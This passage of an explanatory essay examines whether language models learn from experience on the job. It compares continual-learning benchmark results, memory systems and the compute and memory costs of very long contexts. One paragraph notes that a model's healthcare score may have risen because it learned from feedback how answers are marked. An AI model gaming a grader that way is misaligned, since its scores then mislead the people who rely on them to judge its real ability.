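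Language models have storage well above the human level and training compute near it on the central estimate, so a shortage of either is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This conclusion is firmer for storage than for compute, because Carlsmith does not rule out that the brain needs $10^{21}$ operations per second. If it does, models have had only a tiny fraction of a person's computation. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues for lowering his estimate somewhat, but also cites a forecast that expects human-level AI to need orders of magnitude more.

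Too little compute per piece of text may still explain why models learn inefficiently. On the central estimate, the brain performs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 20 years, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$ for each of the 350 million words a person encounters in that time. K2's training used about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ operations per word, roughly 7,000 times fewer. The real gap is smaller, because much of the brain's work goes into seeing and moving.

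Repeated passes over the same text, the obvious remedy, produced no acceleration in Frank's models, but those models were tiny. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training models with several trillion weights on small, varied collections of text, with unusually large adjustments at each step. Its author thinks the idea is probably wrong. If it worked, the limit on learning would lie partly in compute and partly in training.

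Brain-like computation does not seem too expensive for a single job. Carlsmith listed a chip that could perform about $10^{14}$ operations per second at around $10,000 in 2020, so ten of them, at about $100,000, would reach his central figure for the brain. They would also need suitable memory and connections, and above all software that turned six months of computation into lasting knowledge.

### What evolution contributed

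Amodei compares training with evolution. If hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as training for the brain, the human computation total may exceed any model's. But evolution adds little to the storage total. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits. Adding Landauer's billion bits gives at most about 7 billion, roughly a third of one percent of what K2's weights could hold at 2 bits each.

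The genome also can't contain the name of a valve supplier or a firm's spending limit. People inherit a good way of learning such things, and if models lack one, the fault lies in their architecture or training. More compute might help developers find a better design, but enlarging the present one might not fix the problem. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* doubts that the brain has a secret design. It notes that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, and that learning rules modelled on biology have done no better than the standard method of training networks. The objection about inheritance is also much weaker for learning on the job, because a trained model starts with a great deal of prior learning too.

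### Fast and slow memory

In people, lasting knowledge depends on two parts of the brain working together. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains a theory of how they do this, partly inspired by catastrophic forgetting in artificial networks. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store an event after one exposure. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, takes in the new memory gradually, mixed with other experiences, so that learning it doesn't erase old memories.

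Some of this learning seems to happen during sleep. In sleeping rats, hippocampal cells repeat firing patterns from the animal's earlier activity, and many neuroscientists think this replay helps train the cortex. Some researchers now give language models an offline "sleep" phase based on this replay.

A language model's context and weights roughly correspond to these two stores, but nothing automatically moves a fact from one to the other. The essay adds that the brain has no such sharp boundary, since changes in synapses can last from milliseconds to a lifetime. This difference supports the architecture explanation in its broad sense, but it doesn't prove that models must copy the brain. The essay leaves open whether notes, retrieval and occasional retraining would together be enough.

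### What people leave to writing and institutions

Much of the knowledge people accumulate is kept in written records rather than in anyone's memory. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and English textbooks at fewer than 16 billion. Together, that is almost 60 times as many words as a student has encountered by college age. They believe that all this text contains fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Learning 14 billion bits would take 14 lifetimes at Landauer's rate. Sciences and legal systems can grow beyond what one person retains because people write down what they learn, and universities, courts and firms preserve the records, correct them and teach newcomers to use them.

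The buyer also depends on the firm's files and her colleagues. A fair comparison would give her and the model the same files and the same chance to ask questions. If she had the files and the model didn't, the test would exaggerate the model's shortfall.

However, records can't explain everything. The children in Frank's data were under about three years old, and hardly any child can read at that age. They had adults to talk to but no notes of their own, and they still learned more from each month of listening than from the month before.

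## Measuring whether models build on earlier experience

To measure how much a model gains from earlier experience, researchers run it through a sequence of related tasks twice. In one run the system keeps everything from the earlier tasks, and in the other the researchers reset it before each task. The model, software and tasks are the same both times, so the difference in scores shows how much that experience helped.

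An early design, *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), covered only programming. It put software repairs from the same projects in sequence and proposed testing an agent (a model that works through a task by running programs and using tools) with a searchable memory. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has sequences for six kinds of work: repairing software, tracking radio channels, predicting survival from a fictional disease, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. The tasks in each sequence share something that a system can discover only by doing them, such as an opponent's habits at poker.

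### A database that changes halfway

In the database sequence, the system answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, such as how many verified purchases there are in electronics. The researchers disguised the database. They shortened the column names (price became "prc"), stored electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, left out tables for some product groups, and added columns of unreliable data. The system gets no description of any of this. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question, and a correct answer after $q$ queries scores

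$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

A wrong answer scores zero. A system that has already learned which table holds the electronics reviews and which column marks verified purchases can answer the example question after one query and score 0.93, while one that hasn't needs two or three queries.

After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. They add a column of updated prices for electronics but keep the old price column. They rename one table, delete some of its rows and supply a replacement. They also split the review dates for musical instruments into separate year and month columns and erase 30% of the original timestamps. A query that worked on question 15 may now fail or, worse, return an outdated price without an error. The system therefore has to correct its knowledge as well as keep it, as it would if a buyer's spending limit rose from €5,000 to €8,000.

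For each question $t$, the gain is the reward with the past minus the reward after a reset:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{past}} - r_t^{\text{reset}}$$

The six kinds of work use different scoring scales, so Asawa and colleagues also divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,\text{past}} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{reset}}}$$

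The bars mark averages, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average reward. In education research, a 1998 survey of about 6,000 physics students used a similar normalized gain.

Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored a total of 22.05 on the database questions with its past and 8.20 without it. The gain is 13.85 points. The maximum is 40, so

$$\hat{g} = \frac{22.05 - 8.20}{40 - 8.20} = \frac{13.85}{31.80} \approx 43.6\%$$

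Even a perfect learner could not reach 100%, because the maximum assumes that the system answers every question without any exploratory queries, including the first question about a database it has never seen. The poker maximum likewise comes from a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand.

### What the systems gained

The table shows normalized gain, averaged over the six kinds of work, with 95% confidence intervals. The simplest method leaves the whole history in the model's context. In other methods, the model keeps its own notes or separate software manages the memory. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows.

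| How the system keeps its past | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 16.4% ± 3.8 |
| Model's own notes | 18.2% ± 3.4 | | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | |
| Mem0 | | | 20.2% ± 5.9 | | |
| ACE | | | 8.6% ± 2.5 | | |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% ± 5.7 | | 14.6% (no interval) | | |

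The best system used plain context and captured 25.4% of the available gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems, but the comparisons within each model support only the weaker claim that no memory system clearly beat plain context. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain context tied, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's own notes did slightly better than plain context. ACE cost more than three times as much to run as plain context.

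Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, found much the same with longer sequences. They arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance, and gave the agent feedback after every task. They compared three conditions for two models in three of the fields. The average reward was 0.469 when the agent started each task afresh, 0.585 when it kept its history in context, and 0.582 when it also wrote and revised a library of reusable instructions, so the library made almost no difference on average. It helped when an answer had to match exactly, but keeping only the history usually worked better on open-ended questions.

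Larger models did not clearly gain more from earlier experience. Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's larger line of models, gained 19.5%, compared with 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6, but their intervals overlap. Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their intervals do not overlap. All of these intervals are probably too narrow, because Asawa and colleagues repeated the runs with earlier experience five times but ran the reset version only once. If that reset run scored low by chance, it would inflate the gain in all five comparisons.

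How much a model seems to learn also depends on whether its gain is measured in points or as a share of the possible improvement. In ContinualSkillBench, Opus 4.7 had the highest average score without earlier experience and the smallest average gain from it, 0.058 points. GPT-4o, a much older model, gained 0.077 and GPT-5.3-Codex gained 0.098. But GPT-4o started with a low score, so its gain was only about 10% of the possible improvement, compared with 14% for Opus and 22% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These results are weak evidence against the view that a bigger network will learn more from experience, because there are only a few pairs of models and the companies trained them differently.

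The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed 12 systems in July 2026, as many as the paper had tested, and the top four used the same models. Its averages differ slightly from the paper's. On the leaderboard, Claude Code and plain context both average 24.1% with Sonnet 4.6, so the 1.5-point gap between them in the paper is too small to matter.

### Which kinds of learning produced the gain

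Results for the six kinds of work vary widely around the 25.4% average. Applying the formula to the totals for Sonnet 4.6 with plain context gives about 71% for sales forecasting, 25% for the database, 24% for radio channels and 23% for software repair, but only 7% for the disease studies and 3% for poker. The last two are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Without sales forecasting, the average would fall to about 16%.

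In the sales result, part of the gain from earlier experience may come from having more data to analyse, which is useful but requires little learning by the model. Each year the system receives one store's figures for the previous year only, and the fictional company deletes older ones. A system with earlier experience can keep its files between years, including old sales figures and even trained forecasting programs.

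The radio sequence separates memory from ability especially well. The system sees 90 scans one at a time and has to report every channel in use, including those that are silent during a scan and so don't appear in it. After a reset, all 12 systems scored 19.8 out of 90. When they kept their earlier experience, they scored between 19.8 (ACE) and 46.2 (GPT-5.4 with plain context). A stronger model had no advantage until it could remember earlier scans. But the task mostly requires keeping a list, which is the simplest of the four abilities that make up cumulative knowledge.

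The disease studies require the system to connect information from five studies that arrive one after another, each with its own column names and a biased selection of patients. The system has to estimate survival for 36 groups, some of which can't be observed in the current study. In one run, an agent reached the fifteenth of the 20 datasets after seeing the missing variables described in earlier ones. It decided that these variables belonged to "a different study schema" and gave 28 groups the same estimates, even though the relevant information was in its notes. This suggests that connecting information is harder for these systems than keeping it. The sequence is also hard because the system gets no score between datasets, so it can't easily tell that its method has failed.

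### Keeping old lessons while learning new ones

A system that holds on to old knowledge may be slow to accept new knowledge, and one that adapts quickly may lose what it knew. Researchers call these two qualities stability and plasticity, and improving one often comes at the expense of the other. Asawa and colleagues measure both by dividing each sequence at the points where conditions change, such as the arrival of a new poker opponent:

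$$\hat{g} = f_B\,\frac{\bar{r}_B^{\,\text{past}} - \bar{r}_B^{\,\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{reset}}} + f_W\,\frac{\bar{r}_W^{\,\text{past}} - \bar{r}_W^{\,\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{reset}}}$$

The first term, stability, covers the boundary tasks $B$. These are the first tasks under each set of conditions, when the system can rely only on what it learned before. The second term, plasticity, covers the remaining tasks $W$, when the system already has some experience of the new conditions. The factors $f_B$ and $f_W$ are the fractions of tasks in each group. Boundary tasks are rare (5 of the 120 poker hands, if each new opponent counts as a change), so stability makes up a small part of the total regardless of how the system performs. The measure is therefore better for comparing the stability of two systems than for comparing one system's stability with its plasticity.

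Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes had the highest stability but adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

One agent's sales forecasts show poor stability. The agent learned that it had overestimated demand in New York, so it predicted flat sales of a king-size bed frame for the next five years. The following year it concluded that it had underestimated demand there and predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same product. Its overall scores in the two years before this reversal were 0.945 and 0.936. It had years of evidence about New York but gave more weight to the latest result.

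Experience can also make a system worse. Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands of poker, but 317 when the researchers reset it before each hand.

### When extra time replaces experience

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran the same comparison on small machine-learning projects and included newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Example projects were forecasting electricity demand and finding an equation that fits noisy measurements. The agent had 30 minutes per project and could submit several solutions, but had to choose one at the end. Related projects came in sequences of three to five. In the run with earlier experience, the agent kept its conversation, code and results from one project to the next.

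Qin and colleagues recorded each agent's best solution so far at four points in the 30 minutes. The table shows how far ahead the agents with earlier experience were, on a scale of 0 to 100, and how long each version took to produce a first working solution.

| Agent | 7.5 min | 15 min | 22.5 min | 30 min | First working solution, with past / after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +44.6 | +26.1 | +13.2 | +1.7 | 9.5 / 18.7 min |
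| Sonnet 4.6 | +26.7 | +21.3 | +24.6 | +6.9 | 7.7 / 16.3 min |
| GPT-5.4 | +18.9 | +1.6 | −6.2 | −0.5 | 8.4 / 9.2 min |
| Opus 5 | +18.3 | +19.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 | 7.7 / 11.1 min |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +11.4 | +9.5 | +3.5 | −1.2 | 6.1 / 8.5 min |
| Mean | +24.0 | +15.7 | +6.5 | +1.2 | |

Agents with experience led reset agents by 24.0 points at a quarter of the time limit and by 1.2 points at the end. Much of the early lead comes from the scoring rule, because an agent scores zero until it submits a working solution. Each reset agent took more than 7.5 minutes on average to submit one, so many still had no score at the first checkpoint. When Qin and colleagues measured from each agent's first working solution and averaged the lead over the remaining time, experience gave Sonnet 4.6 a lead of 6.6 points and no other agent a lead of more than 1.5. When they also subtracted the quality of that first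 solution, all five agents with experience did worse than the reset ones. Experience helped agents reach a working solution sooner, and often a better one, but it did not help them improve on it.

Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent whose chosen solutions were much better with earlier experience, by 7.6 points on average. About 6.6 of those points came from two of the nine project groups, finding equations and forecasting for energy systems. Its median gain was 1.3 points. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. They repeated the full comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, and its average lead over the 30 minutes varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the 6.1 points they report for it. The small differences at the deadline are therefore unreliable, but all five agents did better with earlier experience at both of the first two checkpoints.

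For these projects, memory and compute seem to be partial substitutes. Agents with experience reached a good solution sooner, but agents without it caught up when they had longer to work. In a further experiment, Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes for one group of projects, and experience improved the final score by less as the time increased. Time isn't quite the same as compute, since an agent spends some of it waiting for its programs to finish, but a longer run generally uses more compute.

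This result can't be extended to months of work. An agent took at most 30 minutes to discover what it learned in an earlier project, so another agent could plausibly rediscover it in a similar time, but rediscovering six months of experience might take six months. The projects also came with the data needed to solve them, whereas much of what people learn at work is not contained in the task they are given. A model could think about a €6,000 order for a week without working out that the firm had raised its limit to €8,000, because it would have to ask someone or find a record.

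Even where compute can replace experience, the system has to repeat the computation on every task. After a reset, Sonnet 4.6 took 8.6 minutes longer to produce a working solution. Over 100 projects, that would add up to more than 14 hours.

The study found slight evidence of building, the last of the four abilities in the buyer's example. In three groups of projects with artificial data and a known common structure, four of the five agents had a larger average lead on every later project than on the first. But each sequence had only five projects, too few to show whether the benefit would keep growing, as it did for the children in Frank's study.

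Qin and colleagues also tested whether written lessons could replace a continuous session. Each agent started every project afresh but received cards on which it had recorded its earlier findings, the evidence for them and the conditions in which they applied. Other runs used cards from unrelated projects or no cards. Three agents produced better first solutions with relevant cards than with unrelated ones, but all three then took longer to find good solutions. Final scores changed little or got worse. One very specific card led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model. Accurate notes therefore don't always help, because an agent also has to recognise when an old lesson doesn't apply.

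### Completion scores without a comparison run

The *Continual Learning Exam*, the source of the earlier processor-maintenance example, contains 120 such sequences of five levels each. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels when it received feedback after a failure and one chance to resubmit, and 42.2% without either. With feedback, it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 sequences.

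The agents carried their notes and saved procedures from one sequence to the next, but the researchers did not run a version without them. They acknowledge that resetting the agent before each sequence would show how much the retained knowledge contributed. The difference between 42.2% and 47.7% measures the combined benefit of feedback and a second attempt, which even a system that forgot everything afterwards could gain.

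A simple calculation shows why the missing comparison matters. Suppose a system learns nothing and has a 76% chance of passing any level it reaches. The share of levels it passes would be

$$\frac{0.76 + 0.76^2 + 0.76^3 + 0.76^4 + 0.76^5}{5} \approx 47\%$$

and it would complete about 25% of the sequences. Opus 5 passed 47.7% of levels and completed 23.3% of sequences. Its real chance of passing varied between levels, so the calculation doesn't show that it learned nothing, but its overall scores are about what a system without any learning could produce.

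The low completion rates don't show a failure to learn either. Later levels have longer checklists, averaging 37 items at the fifth level and 19 at the first, and the agent must satisfy every item to pass. An agent could fail because it forgot an earlier finding or because the work was too hard. Researchers could separate these causes with the existing benchmark, which lets an agent start at a later level with the necessary files prepared. If an agent that had done the first three levels itself did better on the fourth than one that had only received the files, that would be evidence of learning.

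The exam shows that the harness affects how much work an agent completes. Six models each ran in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent also used 1.9 times as many tokens, partly because its agents reached more levels. Without a run in which each harness starts afresh, nobody can tell whether Hermes-Agent helps models learn or only helps them complete more of the work.

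### How the tests can mislead

Subtracting the reset score removes most of what a model already knew, but prior knowledge can still distort the result. A model that recognises a public dataset may apply a known solution immediately, whether or not it has access to earlier experience, so that experience can do little to improve its score. Qin and colleagues gave their datasets neutral names to prevent this. Guan and colleagues took their tasks from public benchmarks, which the models may have encountered in training.

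A system can also raise its score by learning how answers are marked. In the healthcare tasks of ContinualSkillBench, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact-match questions rose from 0.32 to 0.86 when it kept its history. It may have learned about medicine or learned from the feedback how to phrase its answers, and either would raise the score.

In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) criticise recent benchmarks for using task sequences with little analysis of how the tasks relate. If the tasks have little in common, a low gain reflects the sequence more than the system. Their benchmark uses controlled sequences in programming, research and language reasoning, and they also ask whether agents can avoid interference from irrelevant experience. Guan and colleagues analysed their own sequences and found that earlier tasks covered only 35.5% of the core skills that later tasks required,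 so even an ideal learner could not have drawn on earlier tasks for the rest.

All these sequences are also short compared with a job. Continual Learning Bench has 12 to 120 tasks per sequence, and five half-hour projects take an agent two and a half hours, while the factory buyer works for 125 days. A short history is more likely to fit into the context, which favours the plain-context systems that came out ahead. A longer one would force a system to discard or compress its experience, and dedicated memory software might then do better. A longer sequence could either increase or reduce the gain, because it offers more to learn but also more chances to keep a false belief.

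None of the results shows how far models fall short of people. Experts checked that the tasks in Continual Learning Bench were realistic and that a system could learn from them, but Asawa and colleagues report no human scores. A model that captured 25.4% of the available gain would be close to human performance if people captured 30%, but far below it if they captured 80%.

The tests also provide little evidence about architecture. Asawa and colleagues allow systems that update their weights but tested none, and the other experiments also kept the weights frozen. Frozen weights could explain the low gains, but poor use of the context or training that never rewarded learning across tasks could explain them equally well.

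## What longer context costs and how well models use it

In those tests, keeping the whole history in the context did about as well as any memory software, but the histories were short. Amodei expects much longer contexts to do the same for months of work. In their interview, Patel suggested that six months of experience might take 100 million tokens, about a hundred times the context window of a leading 2026 model.

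### Memory for six months

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's layout. Take a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 64 attention heads in each. To save memory, the 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Each key and each value is 128 numbers wide, and each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One token therefore adds

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{key, value}} \times \underbrace{80}_{\text{layers}} \times \underbrace{8}_{\text{sets}} \times \underbrace{128}_{\text{width}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{bytes}} = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.33 \text{ MB}$$

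A million tokens take up 328 GB, more than twice as much as the model's weights (140 GB). A hundred million tokens take up 33 TB.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the 33 TB would fill about 410 of them. At $3.85 per chip-hour, a rental price from September 2026, keeping one buyer's history ready for use would cost about $1,600 an hour, far more than the buyer earns. The company could move the cache to cheaper storage between questions, but it would have to load it back to answer one. The chips then read all 33 TB for every token they produce. Each H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its share, so a reply of 1,000 tokens costs about $10. The arithmetic for each token would take less than a millisecond, so the processors would spend most of their time waiting for memory.

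The figure of 100 million is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on what the record contains. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads about 30,000 tokens of text a day and produces another 60,000 by thinking for six hours at the speed of speech, and it rounds the total to 100,000. A screen recording uses far more tokens. At 250 tokens per image and two images a second, it reaches a million in about half an hour. The table applies both rates to the factory buyer's 125 eight-hour days. The last column gives the compute needed to read the record once, as a share of the compute used to train the model.

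| Record of six months' work | Tokens | KV cache | One reading, share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and thoughts | 12.5 million | 4.1 TB | 0.003% |
| Patel's figure | 100 million | 33 TB | 0.2% |
| Screen recording | 1.8 billion | 590 TB | 67% |

### Reading once and answering many times

The last column rises so steeply because of attention. Comparing a query with the key of one earlier token takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions, and adding that token's value to the average takes the same again. That makes $4 \times 128$ operations per head, and over 64 heads and 80 layers

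$$4 \times 128 \times 64 \times 80 \approx 2.6 \times 10^6 \text{ operations per earlier token}$$

The rest of the forward pass costs the same however long the text is. The model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so 70 billion weights take $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations. The two costs are equal when the number of earlier tokens is

$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{11}}{2.6 \times 10^6} \approx 53{,}000$$

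Beyond that length, about 130 pages, the model uses more arithmetic for attending to earlier text than for everything else. At a million tokens, attending to earlier text takes about 19 times as much arithmetic as everything else.

When a model reads a text of $N$ tokens, each token looks back over half the text on average. Reading 100 million tokens therefore takes

$$1.4 \times 10^{11} N + 2.6 \times 10^6 \, \frac{N^2}{2} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

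Almost all of this comes from the squared term. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes $6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so a single reading takes about 0.2% as many. That reading would cost around $35,000 on H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

A firm might pay $35,000 once for an assistant that knew everything the buyer knew. But if the provider deleted the cache after each reply and reread the history for the next, 480 replies would take as much arithmetic as the training run. If it kept the cache, it would have to pay for the memory to store it. At 100 million tokens, memory and repeated use become a problem well before the arithmetic of a single reading. A screen recording is long enough that even a single reading is a serious obstacle, since doubling the length quadruples the arithmetic.

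### What long contexts cost in practice

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured the cost of generating text with three open models on rented H100s. For each context limit, they sent requests of varied lengths up to that limit and increased the number of simultaneous requests until the chips reached their maximum tokens per second. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens made each generated token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. These figures exclude the cost of reading the input, which the chips had already processed.

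In the worked example, much of the extra cost of long conversations arises because fewer of them fit in memory at once. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, and the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB. The remaining 500 GB can hold about 93 conversations of 16,000 tokens, but only five of 256,000, so fewer users share the cost of each pass through the weights. Even with a single request at a time, tokens late in a long context took about twice as long for several of the smaller models that Belcak and colleagues ran on a desktop machine.

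Prices reflect part of the cost of longer context. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists OpenAI's November 2026 model at $8 per million input tokens. Once a request passes 272,000 tokens, the price of all its input doubles and the price of its output rises by half. A 900,000-token request therefore costs $14.40 for input alone. If the text is still in OpenAI's cache from an earlier request, the input price falls by 95%, to 72 cents. Even at that price, an agent that takes 500 steps with that much text in context would run up $360 in input charges. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a 98% discount on cached input for Anthropic's competing model. Prices also depend on competition, so they are only a rough guide to cost, but the discounts make sense if reading a text costs far more than briefly storing and reusing a cache of it.

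GPT-2 had a context window of 1,024 tokens, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a million by 2025, and the leading models are still at about that length. Reaching 100 million would take 16 months at the thirtyfold annual growth that Epoch AI reported, but more than six years if windows only doubled each year.

Some developers advertise windows of 10 million tokens, and the start-up Magic advertised 100 million in 2024, so software can accept such lengths. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run. This is direct evidence that compute limits how much text a model can take in, but it doesn't show how much the model would have learned from the extra nine million tokens.

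### Cheaper kinds of attention

Grouped-query attention makes the cache in the example one-eighth the size it would be if all 64 heads had their own keys and values. Many current models shrink the cache further by changing what some layers attend to.

A layer with sliding-window attention covers only a fixed number of the most recent tokens. In Step 3.7 Flash, three out of four layers use a 512-token window, and the fourth uses full attention, which covers the whole context. Google's Gemma 4 31B also mixes both types, with a 1,024-token window. Information from further back can still reach the current token through the full-attention layers.

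Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a table of fixed size. In its simplest form, each head keeps a table $S$, adds every new token to it and uses the query to read from it:

$$S_j = S_{j-1} + v_j k_j^{\top}, \qquad z_j = S_j q_j$$

With keys and values 128 numbers wide, the table holds $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens, and it never grows. Everything the head has processed overlaps in that space, so it can't retrieve every detail of a long text. Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3 Coder Next use a refined version called Gated DeltaNet, in which old contents can fade and new ones can overwrite them. They use it in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth.

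Sparse attention keeps the whole cache, but each query attends to only some of the earlier tokens. This reduces arithmetic and the time spent reading the cache, but not storage, because the next query may need a token that this one skipped. Sandlund counts recent models from DeepSeek and the GLM-5 series among those that mix full attention with linear or sparse layers.

The table shows how each design would change the 80-layer example at a million tokens. The sparse row is based on an assumed 2,048 selected tokens per query and excludes the computation needed to select them.

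| Design | KV cache | Attention operations per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, separate keys and values for all 64 heads | 2,620 GB | 2.6 trillion |
| Full attention, 8 shared sets (as in Llama 3) | 328 GB | 2.6 trillion |
| Three layers in four see only the last 4,096 tokens | 83 GB | 0.66 trillion |
| Three layers in four use linear attention | 82 GB | 0.66 trillion |
| Sparse selection in every layer | 328 GB | 0.005 trillion |

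Replacing three of every four full-attention layers with layers that store much less cuts the memory to about a quarter, so a history of 100 million tokens would take 8 TB instead of 33. The remaining full-attention layers still store every token, so memory use keeps growing with the length of the text. Qwen 3 Coder Next had the steepest cost increase of the three models Belcak and colleagues studied, even though most of its layers use linear attention. This is probably because it uses only 3 billion weights for each token, which leaves so little other work that even a small cache makes a large relative difference.

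Removing the remaining full-attention layers would keep compute per token constant as the context grows. Belcak and colleagues observe that researchers have repeatedly proposed such designs but popular models have never fully adopted them.

### Finding one fact and combining many

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a context length only limits how much text a model can take in, and that the length at which a model fails to find facts in a text can differ from the length at which it fails to combine them. If the buyer asks what the valve supplier promised in April, the model has to find one message, but if she asks which suppliers have become less punctual since January, it has to find all the deliveries, group them by supplier and compare the months.

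MRCR is a demanding test of how well a model finds information in a long conversation. The conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce its answer to a specified one. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models that all advertised a million-token window. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had looked nearly perfect at short lengths, but it couldn't be tested beyond 256,000 tokens because its window stopped there.

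OpenAI has since reported scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in the same range where GPT-5.4 scored 36.6%. All three models have windows of about a million tokens, so within a year OpenAI had largely solved finding information in long contexts without enlarging the window.

GraphWalks is a common test of how well models combine information from a long text. The text is a long list of links between points in a network. Some questions ask which points link directly to a given point ("parents"), and others ask the model to start at a point and follow the links outward for a number of steps ("breadth-first search"). Agentpedia gives Claude Mythos 5's results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card as F1 scores, which penalise both omitted and incorrect points. Sandlund ran GPT-5.4 on RULER, which consists mostly of tasks that involve finding information, and on OOLONG-synth,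 which strings together many short items and asks, for example, how many belong to a certain category.

| Test | Model | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding: MRCR, 8 requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| Mostly finding: RULER | GPT-5.4 | 95.4% (10K) | 95.4% (320K) |
| Combining: GraphWalks search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
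| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| Combining: OOLONG-synth | GPT-5.4 | 71.8% (10K) | 47.9% (320K) |

The clearest comparison is for GPT-5.4, which was tested on both tasks at the same lengths. It found information as well at 320,000 tokens as at 10,000, but its score on OOLONG, which tests combining information, fell by a third. Sandlund used only 30 OOLONG questions at each length, so each OOLONG score could be off by 10 points or more, though the scores fell fairly steadily over six lengths. Guessing also works less well on the longer documents (16% rather than 23%), which may explain some of the fall.

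Mythos 5 was better than the older Opus 4.8 at combining information, and its lead was larger at a million tokens than at 256,000. Models are therefore improving at combining information too, though from a lower level. The GraphWalks figures date from June, and the best models for finding information have improved a good deal since then.

### Separating length from difficulty

A longer text can also pose a harder task, so a lower score on it doesn't show that length caused the problem. In OOLONG-synth, a longer document contains more items to classify and count, and a person would also make more mistakes with 3,000 items than with 100. Likewise, a longer list of links describes a bigger network.

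To isolate the effect of length, a test should keep the question and the relevant facts the same and add only irrelevant text. The simplest finding tasks in RULER work this way, and GPT-5.4's steady score suggests that length alone does little harm to finding, at least up to 320,000 tokens. BABILong uses the same method to test how well models combine facts. It scatters a few short facts, such as who picked up an object and where that person went, through the text of a book. Only the amount of book text changes, from 64,000 to a million tokens in the version Belcak and colleagues used.

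The opposite experiment holds the length fixed and makes the task harder. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports such tests at 128,000 tokens, with models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several models did quite well on the basic versions, but all the models' scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. GraphWalks shows the same thing on a smaller scale. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when it had to find the direct links to a point and 79.4 when it had to follow links for several steps. So a model may fail to work out the answer even when the context contains everything it needs and is a length it can handle.

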